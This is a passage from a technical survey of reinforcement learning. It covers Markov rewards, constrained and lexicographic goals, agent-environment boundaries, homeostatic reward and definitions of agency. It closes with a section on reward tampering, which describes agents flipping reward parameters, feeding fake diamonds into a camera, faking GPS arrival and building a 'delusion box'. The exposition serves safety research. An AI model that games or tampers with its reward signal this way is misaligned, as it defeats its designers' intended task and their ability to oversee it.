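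Their condition is close to the fifth axiom, but it allows factors above 1. If a rescue in the can example cancels three cans, its reward is −7 and its factor is 8, since the cans that follow a rescue are worth more to Alice. Memoryless preferences permit this, but the Markov Reward Theorem caps the factor at 1. Bowling and colleagues state that the two conditions are equivalent without the cap. That needs a small correction when the factor is 0, because all futures after $t$ are then equally good, which violates memorylessness as they write it. A later version of the axiom has a separate clause for such final events.

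### Whose goal it is

So far the reward has been a function of what the agent observes. Bowling and colleagues call these subjective goals, because the preferences are about the experiences of whoever holds them. Usually, though, a designer has the goal and the agent pursues it, and the two may observe different things. Alice might watch the office through a camera while the robot senses only its battery and nearby cans. In this case, called objective goals, the theorem applies to Alice's preferences over her own observations.

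Alice then has to send the robot a number. Bowling and colleagues let her apply the discounts first, so that the robot can add up what it receives. In the example with shrinking values, the first three cans earn rewards of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. This keeps the usual interface, but the robot can't predict the next reward unless it knows how many cans it has delivered. A goal may therefore have a reward that is Markov given Alice's observations but looks history-dependent to the robot. As in the two-state task, adding a record of the past to what Alice observes can make it possible to represent a goal that fails the fifth axiom with a Markov reward.

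### A constraint on the average

Many practical goals have the form "do as much as possible of one thing while keeping another within a limit". Researchers model them as constrained MDPs, which have one reward to maximize and a limit on the expected total of another. Bowling and colleagues test them on an agent that chooses L or R twice. The four possible histories have these payoffs:

| History | Main reward | Constrained reward |
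|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximize the expected main reward while keeping the expected constrained reward at 0 or above. Any lottery that meets the constraint ranks above any lottery that doesn't. A fair coin toss between RL and RR has an expected main reward of 0.5 and an expected constrained reward of 0, so it meets the constraint and ranks above LL, which has a main reward of 1 and a constrained reward of −1.

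Mixing each option equally with RR turns the coin toss into a lottery with payoffs of 0.25 and 0.5, and LL into one with payoffs of 0.5 and 0. Both mixtures meet the constraint, so the one with LL is preferred because its main reward is higher. Mixing both options with RR has therefore reversed the preference between them, which violates independence.

Continuity fails too. A coin toss between RL and RR beats one between LR and RR, because both just meet the constraint and the first has a higher main reward. Both beat LL. But any mixture of the best option with LL violates the constraint, however small the share of LL, so no mixture is exactly as good as the middle option. (Bowling and colleagues use RR as the worst option and call it infeasible, but their own payoffs make it feasible. With LL in its place the argument works.)

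The failure of independence affects planning. Suppose a fair coin lands heads and the agent must do RR, or lands tails and the agent may choose. Before the toss, the best plan is to do LL on tails, because the surplus from heads offsets the violation. After tails, an agent that applies the constraint from that point on rejects LL. Its preferences about what to do next depend on a past that didn't happen. Bowling and colleagues think this is harder to accept than a violation of independence in the abstract, and they compare it to a person who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but takes the $100 when the day arrives. Still, someone who has to limit a fleet's average emissions may want this kind of offsetting, and that aim can be reasonable even though the theorem shows that no reward function represents it.

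### Safety before everything else

A goal's preferences can violate the continuity axiom but satisfy the others. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that such preferences still have a utility, but it consists of several numbers instead of one. These utilities are compared lexicographically, like words in a dictionary, so each number matters only if all the earlier ones are tied.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) extend this result to sequences of events. They add a disaster, an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. The utility then needs exactly two numbers. The first is minus the probability of disaster, and the second is the expected ordinary utility, with disaster counted as 0. In their four-step planning example, the agent chooses the poorer side of the map when it is safer and the richer side when the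 risks are equal.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that lexicographic problems, like ordinary MDPs, have a fixed, deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, whereas the best policy in a constrained MDP may need to randomize and may depend on where the agent starts. But their proof assumes a discount below 1 on every component, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover their safety example, which doesn't discount the probability of disaster.

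Shakerinava and colleagues also compare lexicographic optimization with a penalty and a constraint, using an agent that must reach a target near an unsafe region. With lexicographic optimization, the agent goes all the way around the region. In their example, a penalty for time spent in the region leads the agent to cut through it, and a constraint can produce either path, depending on how much risk it allows. If there are finitely many policies, a large enough penalty would also select the safest path, but how large depends on the environment. They accept that simpler scalar rewards may suffice when the environment is known and fixed.

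The drawback of lexicographic preferences is that no gain in the second number can make up for any loss in the first. If nearly every action changes the chance of disaster a little, the number of cans will hardly ever affect the agent's choice. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals with no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice.

### Variance and incomparable values

Someone who dislikes risk might subtract a penalty for variance from the expected return. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between an action worth 0 and an action worth 1. Always choosing the action worth 1 gives a return of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a return of 1. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, the second policy is better. That policy depends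 on the first reward, so if the state doesn't record that reward, no Markov reward can make it the only optimal policy.

Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and propose adding the missing information to the state. A reward can then produce the best behaviour, but it doesn't fully represent the preference, because a variance penalty also violates independence. With a penalty of 3, a sure return of 1 scores 1 and beats a coin toss between 1 and 2, which scores 0.75. Mixing each equally with a sure return of 2 changes the scores to 0.75 and about 1.19, which reverses the order. So no utility function, even one that depends on the whole history, ranks all lotteries as the penalty does.

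Completeness can fail for a different reason. A judge may be unable to rank a just outcome against a merciful one, even though she doesn't consider them equally good. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to either would make it the better one, but if they are incomparable, it may not. A reward function assigns each outcome a number, so one always ranks higher or the two tie. These numbers can match every comparison the judge makes, but they also add comparisons she declined to make. Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without completeness in 1962.

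### Three impossibility proofs

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate examine three common classes of task and ask when a scalar Markov reward can rank all policies correctly, with the states, actions, transitions and discount held fixed. They require the full ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also compare the imperfect policies that training produces.

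For tasks with several rewards, they prove that a single reward can replace them only if a weighted sum of the originals could too. For example, a goal might judge each policy by the lower of its two totals. One policy earns totals of 10 and 0, another earns 0 and 10, and a third earns 5 and 5. The third is best under this goal, but any weighted sum gives it the average of the other two policies' scores, so it can't score higher than both. Apart from degenerate cases, the same theorem shows that a single reward can't represent lexicographic goals, goals that count how many thresholds a policy reaches, or goals with a constraint.

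Their theorem on risk concerns a designer who values each additional unit of return less than the last, for instance by taking the return's logarithm. It assumes a fixed discount of at least 0.5 and considers every conceivable infinite run. If two Markov rewards rank all runs in the same order, then one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. A Markov reward therefore can't represent a curved function of the return. This result depends on the fixed discount. The example with shrinking can values is risk-averse, since one sure can has utility 0.5 while an even chance of two cans or none has 0.375. It still has a Markov reward, because the discount varies with the transition and the cans are counted without any discount for time.

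Modal tasks, the third class, concern what an agent *could* do. "Always be able to return to the start" requires the robot to keep a way back open, even if it never goes back. Skalse and Abate show that in any one environment, some ordinary reward can represent such a task. In an office where the cellar door locks behind the robot, Alice can penalize entering the cellar. But that reward fails in a building where the attic door locks instead. No single ordinary reward works in every environment, unless the modal part of the task makes no real difference. Alice would have to find all the traps herself, which defeats much of the purpose of letting an agent learn.

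*The Reward Hypothesis is False*, a 2022 paper on the same three classes, presents results of this kind as a disproof. They refute the claim that a scalar Markov reward can express every goal people would naturally state. Whether they also refute Sutton's looser wording depends on what a defender may change. If the discount can vary or the state can include the return so far, a reward can express many risk-averse goals. The Markov Reward Theorem doesn't cover modal goals, because they concern possibilities as well as histories. Constraints and worst-case goals violate independence however much the state is enlarged, so a defender has to argue that they aren't coherent goals or that an approximation is good enough. Mathematics can't settle this last dispute, because it is about what should count as a goal.

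A task can still be learnable when no single reward function represents it. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for constrained, lexicographic and risk-sensitive objectives, and for some modal ones. They also warn about reward learning, where a program infers a reward function from human behaviour or judgements. Most such methods fit a scalar Markov reward, so they start from the wrong model whenever the person's preferences don't have that form.

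### Is reward enough for intelligence?

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton claimed in *Reward Is Enough* (2021) that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. Unlike the reward hypothesis, which is about which goals people can write down, this bolder claim is about where abilities come from. Their example is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To do well, it would need to perceive dirt, handle utensils, remember where things are, understand conversation well enough to predict messes, and persuade children to make less mess.

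Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022). According to Shakerinava and colleagues' summary, the reply argues that a scalar reward can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical. The lexicographic example illustrates this worry, because on a single finite scale enough cans can always outweigh a small chance of disaster. This is an objection to using scalar rewards to specify goals, and it leaves open whether maximizing one would produce intelligent abilities.

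In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) objects that the robot in the kitchen example could maximize cleanliness by destroying the utensils and getting rid of the pets and the family. Someone must therefore supply constraints, so part of the intelligence comes from that person. The example shows that cleanliness is a bad reward, but it hardly counts against the claim about abilities, because a robot would also need perception, planning and motor control to destroy a household. Glukhov argues more convincingly that a robot can't be allowed to discover by trial and error that killing is wrong, so it needs some knowledge before it starts collecting rewards.

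In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) also criticize *Reward Is Enough*, which Precup co-wrote. Their argument starts from situations where the agent has no Markov state and often benefits from rearranging its surroundings. People tidy a desk before working or write an address in a notebook, and expert Tetris players rotate pieces on the screen even when they could do it in their heads. Such actions earn no immediate reward, and their later benefit is hard to learn because the Bellman equation treats the missing information as noise.

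Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude that agents need a second principle, coherence, which they describe as a drive towards a good fit between agent and environment. To express it, they replace the real numbers in a standard value estimate with complex numbers, which have an angle as well as a size. The estimate multiplies features of the environment, $\phi$, by the agent's weights, $w$. With complex numbers and angles $\theta_\phi$ and $\theta_w$, the product becomes

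$$w^*\phi = |w||\phi|\,[\cos(\theta_\phi - \theta_w) + i\sin(\theta_\phi - \theta_w)],$$

where $w^*$ is the complex conjugate of $w$. When the angles match, the imaginary part disappears and the real part is as large as it can be for numbers of that size. They interpret the imaginary part as the agent's unresolved confusion. An action could then raise the real value by reducing confusion, without earning any external reward.

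The paper offers no algorithm or experiment, and so far only an analogy links matching angles to a tidy desk. Harutyunyan and colleagues also accept that organizing the workspace may, and should, end up maximizing reward. Their argument is therefore about how an agent learns useful behaviour, rather than about a goal that a reward function can't represent. The difficulty they identify is real, because rewards alone can be a slow and unreliable guide when an action's benefit comes much later.

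## One learning problem with two boundaries between agent and environment

Sutton and Barto let the modeller choose where the agent ends. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, showed that even when the program and the world stay the same, this choice can change the optimal value of a state, the optimal policy, and the guarantees that theorists prove about a learning algorithm.

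### The shrunken game screen

Jiang's main example is a program that learns to play arcade games from the screen image. The original image has a high resolution, so programmers usually shrink it before passing it to a neural network that estimates the value of each action. They can count the shrinking as the last step of the environment or the first step of the agent. The code is the same in both cases, and so is what the program learns.

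The optimal values differ, though, because the states differ. Suppose two full-size screens differ only in a thin line that vanishes when the image shrinks. Every action leads to a return of 1 from one screen and 0 from the other. If the shrinking is part of the agent, the environment has two states, with optimal values of 1 and 0. If it is part of the environment, the agent receives the same state for both screens, and that state's optimal value is 0.5 if the screens are equally common. The optimal value function therefore depends on where the boundary is drawn.

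In a simulated game, the modeller can place the boundary as far back as the computer's memory, including the pseudorandom number generator that decides chance events. Jiang calls this "boundary 0". Nothing beyond it is random, so the optimal player knows every chance event in advance. In a game where the agent earns 1 for guessing a coin toss, the optimal value is 1 at boundary 0 and 0.5 for an agent that can't see the generator. But the average return of a fixed policy doesn't depend on the boundary, because anyone can measure it by running the policy many times from the usual starting point.

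Mixing up the two boundaries can spoil training. Some researchers have trained networks to imitate a search program, which plans by resetting the game to its current state and trying out moves. If the program resets the game by copying the computer's memory, it has access to future dice rolls that the network can't see. Suppose a player chooses one of two routes and then has to name a hidden symbol. On the first route the symbol is A nine times out of ten, and on the second it is A half the time. An expert who can see the symbol always wins and has no reason to prefer either route. A learner who can't see it should take the first route and say A, which wins 90% of the time, but can't infer this from the expert's choices. Jiang constructs a general version of this problem in which optimal demonstrations are useless to a learner that receives less information.

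Stating where the boundary lies can prevent confusion. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) counts the camera as part of the environment that the designer controls, which lets researchers compare agents with different input channels in the same environment and on the same task.

### A guarantee that moves with the boundary

Jiang's smallest example is a contextual bandit, a one-step problem in which the learner sees a context, takes an action and receives a reward. There are two equally likely contexts and only one action, which gives a reward of 1 in the first context and 0 in the second. The learner has a list of candidate reward functions. It picks the one with the lowest average squared error on past data, then takes the action with the highest reward predicted by that function. Here the list has only one candidate, which predicts 0.5 in both contexts.

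A standard theorem says that the learner's expected reward is at least

$$v^* - 2\sqrt{C(\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{approx}})}.$$

Here $v^*$ is the optimal value, and $C$ measures how well the past data cover the available actions (with one action, $C = 1$). The term $\epsilon$ is the error from limited data or imperfect fitting, and $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the mean squared distance between the true reward function and the closest candidate. When the list contains the true function, a condition called *realizability*, $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is 0. Many results in the field assume realizability.

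If the boundary leaves both contexts visible in the environment, the true reward function has the values 1 and 0. The candidate is off by 0.5 in each context, so $\epsilon_{\text{approx}} = 0.25$, and with perfect fitting the guarantee is $0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5$. If the boundary instead makes a step that merges the contexts part of the environment, there is only one context, and its reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The expected reward is 0.5, as the candidate predicts, so realizability holds and the guarantee is 0.5.

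The learner earns 0.5 on average either way, since it has only one action. A guarantee of −0.5 is uninformative when no reward is below 0. Jiang points out that no loss should arise in such a trivial problem, and he uses the example only to show that the standard analysis gives inconsistent results.

More data can't always settle whether realizability holds. When there are so many contexts that none appears twice in the learner's data, two different worlds can produce the same kind of data, a list of new contexts with random ones and zeros beside them. In the first world, a fair coin toss decides whether each visit to a context gives a reward of 1 or 0. In the second, each context has a fixed reward of 1 or 0, assigned at random beforehand. A constant prediction of 0.5 is exactly right in the first world but wrong by 0.5 in every context of the second. Jiang uses this construction to prove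 that no algorithm can reliably check realizability from such data. A learner that could return to the same context several times could soon tell the two worlds apart, but usually only a simulator allows that.

### Averages in place of individual states

Jiang's remedy is to replace assumptions about individual states with assumptions about averages over data. The prediction that a candidate function makes for a recorded event is the same number wherever the boundary lies, so its averages are the same too. He calls a candidate $f$ valid if it meets two conditions:

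- For every policy that some candidate on the list would recommend, the average prediction of $f$ equals the average reward.
- The squared error of any other candidate $f'$ on the data exceeds that of $f$ by exactly the mean squared difference between their predictions.

The constant prediction of 0.5 meets the first condition because the average reward is also 0.5, and it meets the second trivially because there are no other candidates. Jiang proves that the learner's expected reward is at least $v(f) - 2\sqrt{C\epsilon}$, where $v(f)$ is the value of the policy that a valid candidate recommends and $C$ now measures coverage by comparing candidates' predictions. With perfect fitting, this bound is 0.5 under both boundaries. The theorem compares the learner with the policy of a valid candidate because the usual comparison with the optimal policy depends on the boundary.

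The condition on squared error is necessary because a function can have the right average and still be a bad fit. Suppose the reward is 0.5 in both contexts, and the list has two candidates. One predicts 1 in the first context and 0 in the second, and the other predicts 0.6 in both. The first candidate has the correct average, but its squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.01 for the other, so the learner picks the other.

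Jiang extends the result to problems with many steps through an algorithm called Fitted Q-Iteration. In each round, this algorithm fits a function to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, as estimated by the previous round's function. The boundary-invariant version requires that, for every candidate the algorithm might start a round with, the list contains a valid candidate for the quantity it must fit next. The resulting guarantee is

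$$v(f^*) - \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\sqrt{C\epsilon}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^k V_{\max}\right),$$

where $f^*$ is a candidate that a round of ideal fitting leaves unchanged, $k$ is the number of rounds and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the fitting error $\sqrt{C\epsilon}$ has a weight of 200, compared with 2 in the one-step problem.

Jiang says his criterion for whether an analysis is boundary-invariant is "not perfectly rigorous". The theorem doesn't apply when the list has no valid candidate. He indicates how to allow for small violations but leaves a full analysis to later work. The new conditions involve only averages, so they can be tested with data, but checking every candidate against every policy would take a lot of work. He also doesn't want theorists to abandon assumptions that depend on the boundary, because those assumptions make the mathematics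 easier.

### Where the critic sits

We also have to decide which side of the boundary computes the reward. Sutton and Barto choose the environment, which sounds odd for an animal. An apple supplies sugar, but the animal's brain turns the taste of sugar into a reward.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues resolve this in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* by dividing the environment in two. The external environment is the world around the animal. The agent is only the part of the animal that makes decisions, and the internal environment is the rest of the animal, including its muscles, its hunger and a "critic" that computes the reward. The agent sends a decision to the internal environment, the muscles turn it into an action in the outside world, and the critic sends back a reward signal. They note that the division does not materially change the framework and only makes it harder to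 misread.

All of an animal's reward signals come from inside it, so their location can't distinguish curiosity from hunger or explain *intrinsic motivation*, the tendency to do something for its own sake. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window.

Singh and colleagues propose an evolutionary account in which a fitness function scores an animal's whole life. The best reward function is the one that gives a learner the highest expected fitness over the environments it might face. That function may reward exploration as well as eating, if both tend to help the animal reproduce. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to reproductive success.

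### Reward from the state of the body

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give an explicit formula for a critic of this kind. Homeostasis is the regulation of bodily quantities such as temperature and blood sugar around a desired level, the setpoint. If $h_i$ is the current level of quantity $i$ and $h_i^*$ its setpoint, the animal's drive is

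$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m},$$

and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive. The parameters $n$ and $m$ determine how steeply the drive rises as the body moves away from its setpoint.

With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, an animal that lacks only water has a drive equal to its deficit squared. When the deficit is 3 units, drinking one unit lowers the drive from 9 to 4, for a reward of 5. The same drink gives a reward of 1 when the deficit is 1, and −1 when the animal isn't thirsty. Hunger also affects the reward. If the animal is short of 1 unit of water and 3 units of food, the drink lowers the drive only from about 9.06 to 9, for a reward of about 0.06. So the reward is Markov only if the state includes the condition of the body.

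Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, maximizing reward is equivalent to keeping the body close to its setpoint over time. A short calculation in discrete steps shows why. The discounted sum of the reductions in drive is

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t [D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})] = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1}\gamma^{t-1} D(H_t).$$

The initial drive $D(H_0)$ is fixed, so the animal maximizes its return by minimizing the discounted sum of later drives. At $\gamma = 1$ the intermediate terms cancel, so the return depends only on the initial and final drives. An animal that nearly died of thirst and then recovered would have the same return as one that was never in danger, if both started and ended with the same drive.

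The body takes time to absorb food and water, so Keramati and Gutkin suppose that the critic estimates an outcome's effect from its taste and smell. In an older experiment that they model, thirsty animals could peck a key for water. The animals learned to peck when the water arrived in the mouth, but not when the same amount went directly into the stomach through a tube. The total amount of water determined when they stopped drinking, whichever route it took. The theory explains both results because the reward depends on the estimate, while the body's state depends on the water itself. Saccharin, a sweetener without calories, is rewarding because its taste leads to an overestimate. The simulations reproduce the experiment, but they show only that the theory is consistent with the results, because Keramati and Gutkin set the estimate to zero for water that the animal can't taste.

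A later application, *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, includes "the dynamics within the body" in the environment. Singh and colleagues draw the same boundary.

### The complaint that the field misplaces reward

In 2025 the blog post *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* discussed an objection that the researchers Yoav Goldberg and Hadi Vafaii had made on the social network X. They argue that animals have no direct access to the world. A brain receives electrical signals from its neurons and has to infer what caused them. Just as it constructs colour from light, it must infer reward from changes it observes in the world. They conclude that the reward mechanism should be part of the agent.

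The standard reply is that the boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not the edge of its body. An animal can't decide to find hunger pleasant, so its critic lies outside the agent even though it is inside the head. The post quotes Sutton and Barto's reason for this placement, but its own argument is that a brain has to infer its reward, which doesn't show that the agent controls the reward. The argument would also apply to the state, which a brain has to infer too.

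The objection correctly identifies a step that the usual diagram omits: in an animal or a robot, some mechanism has to compute the reward from fallible senses, as the saccharine example shows. Moving that mechanism across the boundary doesn't make it more accurate. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) describes the situation differently, separating the environment (the physical world and its dynamics) from the task (the specific objective). On this view, an office has no built-in reward for collecting cans, and several robots can have different tasks in the same office.

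The post also objects to the common practice of rewarding an agent for surprise or prediction error. People have studied the night sky for millennia, although it is among the most predictable things they see. A stone that always bled in the same way would stop surprising such an agent within days, but a scientist might spend a lifetime trying to explain it. This is a good objection to surprise as a theory of human curiosity, but it concerns the formula for the reward and would apply equally to a reward computed on either side of the boundary.

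If control determines the boundary, the boundary can move as an agent learns. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment. A beginner at the piano presses the keys and then observes the sound of the chord, while an experienced pianist can treat playing the chord as a single action. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the boundary as specific to each agent, whose environment may contain other agents with boundaries of their own.

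### Is a thermostat an agent?

So far only the agent's extent has been in doubt, but the formalism also doesn't identify which side of the boundary is the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a rule that turns histories into actions, and an environment as a rule that turns histories into observations. Swapping the names "action" and "observation" therefore turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

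Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system has agency at all depends on the observer's *reference frame*. They start from a definition by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, which they divide into four properties. To decide whether a system has each property, an observer must make a separate commitment, and together the four commitments form the frame. A thermostat illustrates them:

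- *Individuality* requires a boundary. The thermostat could be the box on the wall, or the box together with the heater.
- *Being the source of one's actions* requires a choice of causal variables. An account that starts at the switch makes the thermostat the source of the heating, but a longer account may trace it to the person who set the dial.
- *Having a goal* requires a way to tell meaningful goals from trivial ones. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill.
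- *Adaptivity* requires a decision about which changes in behaviour count. A thermostat responds to the temperature, but always by the same rule.

Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection that drawing a different boundary merely selects a different system, which may itself definitely be an agent or definitely not be one. They reply that their argument doesn't rest on individuality alone. Their argument about goals is stronger. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything the system does, so determining a goal from behaviour requires some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

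Abel and colleagues' conclusion that the commitments are arbitrary is harder to support, because a judgement can depend on a frame even if some frames are clearly better than others. One could choose the frame that best predicts or explains the system's behaviour, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They mention this option but say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. If a good principle led most observers to the same frame, the paper's claim would have little practical effect.

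### A causal test and its variables

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that could settle some of these cases by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

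Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but ice sends it to the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and going left with probability 0.3. Left becomes the better choice if the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, or if the ice sends the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time. A mouse passes the test if it learns about either change over repeated trials and switches sides.

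To represent this, Kenton and colleagues use two kinds of variables. Object-level variables describe what happens on one run, such as the mouse's position. Mechanism variables describe the rules behind it, such as the slipperiness of the ice and the mouse's own decision rule. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the decision rule changes in response. Moving the cheese once without the mouse's knowledge wouldn't show whether the mouse adapts.

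A thermostat on its own fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that in reinforcement learning, a trained policy that no longer learns usually isn't an agent, while the training process that produced it is.

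The result thus depends on what the experimenter includes in the model. Abel and colleagues quote Kenton and colleagues as acknowledging that discovering an agent is relative to a choice of variables. The abstract of a later version, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, adds the qualification "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". A critic in the LessWrong discussion *discovering agents* argues that the division into object-level and mechanism variables is arbitrary too. In the paper's example of a content recommender, the model of the user behaves like a mechanism variable, but Kenton and colleagues treat it as an object-level variable because other object-level variables depend on it.

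*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for these labels and replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score. The score measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal, more or less competently, than by assuming it chooses at random. In a simpler task with two directions and no ice, a mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the location of the cheese. The investigator still has to choose which variables might be decisions and which might be targets.

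These tests make particular commitments precise, but they don't prove that agency depends on a frame. Abel and colleagues call their argument "purely philosophical" and leave a mathematical definition of a reference frame and a formal proof to future work. At the March 2026 journal club, Abel compared "agency" today to "computation" before Alan Turing defined it precisely.

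## An agent that can change its own reward function

Sutton and Barto place the reward outside the agent, but the agent's actions can still affect the mechanism that computes it, whether that is a counter on a recycling bin or the critic inside an animal's head. Everitt and colleagues study *reward tampering*, in which an agent gains reward by interfering with this mechanism instead of doing the task. The chess program would be tampering if it rewrote the score, but when it learns to capture pieces and lose, the problem is a bad reward function.

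### Rocks and diamonds

The running example is a grid of five by five squares with one diamond and two rocks, which the agent pushes by walking into them. The designer wants diamonds and no rocks in a goal area, so the intended reward on each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. The observed reward depends on two parameters:

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

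Both parameters start with the wrong sign, −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. When the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects them to the intended +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. But each parameter also has its own square in the grid, and stepping on that square flips the parameter's sign. The designer relies on the agent to step on the user's square and stay off the parameter squares. An agent that avoids the user's square or flips a parameter is tampering.

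Suppose all three objects fit in the goal area. Once everything is in place, the rewards per step are:

| Policy | Diamond, rock parameters | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, deliver the diamond | +1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user, deliver both rocks | −1, +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Avoid the user, flip the diamond parameter, deliver everything | +1, +1 | 3 | −1 |

Flipping a parameter and moving more objects takes time. Suppose the honest agent needs 10 steps to deliver the diamond, the tampering agent needs 30 steps to flip the parameter and deliver everything, and neither earns anything until it finishes. In a run of 100 steps, the honest agent's observed and intended totals are both 90. The tampering agent's observed total is 210 and its intended total is −70. The tampering agent has the higher observed total in any run longer than 40 steps. A designer could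 therefore remove the incentive to tamper by keeping runs short, but would have to know how long the tampering takes.

This example is a valid MDP. If the state includes the two parameters, the reward is a fixed Markov function of the state, and the optimal policy is to flip the parameter and then deliver everything. Flipping the parameter counts as tampering only because the designer regards two of the squares as a reward function and has expectations about how the agent will treat them. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard MDP can't define reward tampering. They add two variables, the intended parameters $\Theta_*$ and the implemented parameters $\Theta_t$. The implemented parameters can change from step to step, and both the user and the agent can influence them.

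### How to read a causal influence diagram

A *causal influence diagram* can show where an incentive to tamper could arise. Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, diamond nodes for the rewards it tries to maximize, and round nodes for everything else. A solid arrow means one variable may affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

The direction of a solid arrow matters because the diagram has to predict the effects of actions. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of rain and slippery pavements. Statistics about the two fit an arrow in either direction, but making a pavement slippery doesn't cause rain.

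In the grid, the agent's first action can affect the next reward along two chains of arrows:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2.$$

The designer wants the agent to use the chain through the state $S_2$, which records where the objects are. If the agent uses the chain through $\Theta_2$, it is tampering with the reward function.

An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring something about if it can do so and if doing so would raise its observed reward. It can have such a goal for a variable only if the variable lies on a chain of arrows in the diagram from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. If a variable affects reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence it is to make it more informative, as when someone cleans a thermometer before reading it.

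The diagram can't prove that an incentive exists, because an arrow means only that one variable *may* affect another. If the implemented function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the diagram would still contain the chain through $\Theta_2$, but the agent would gain nothing by changing the parameters. It also gains nothing in a 20-step run of the grid, which is too short for it to profit from the flip. A conclusion that an agent lacks an incentive therefore depends on the missing arrows, and each missing arrow is an assumption that the designer can get wrong.

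### Tampering with what the reward function receives

An agent can also leave the reward function alone and change the information that reaches it. For example, a self-driving car could use a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and then stop driving.

In another version of the grid, the agent and the reward function share a camera that shows only four squares. The reward is the number of diamonds that the latest image shows in the goal area. Stepping on one special square adds a fake diamond to the image, and the fake stays in the same place in the image as the agent moves. An agent that covers all four visible squares with fakes and then walks to the goal area gets the maximum observed reward without delivering any diamonds, even though the reward function still correctly counts the diamonds shown in the image.

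In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described an extreme case, the *delusion box*. As Everitt and colleagues present it, a highly capable agent builds a box around itself and its reward function, which gives it complete control over the function's inputs. The agent can then produce any reward, whatever happens outside the box.

An agent that falsifies its observations makes worse decisions if it also relies on them to choose its actions. For example, a car that navigates by a GPS signal it has falsified can't use that signal to find a charging station. If the reward function has a separate camera, however, the agent can falsify that camera's image without affecting its own view. A designer who installs a separate camera as a safeguard may therefore strengthen the agent's incentive to tamper.

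### Judging the future by the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of reward function tampering, while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. His solution, published in 2007, was to let an agent judge future states by the reward function it has now. At time $k$, the agent maximizes

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t).$$

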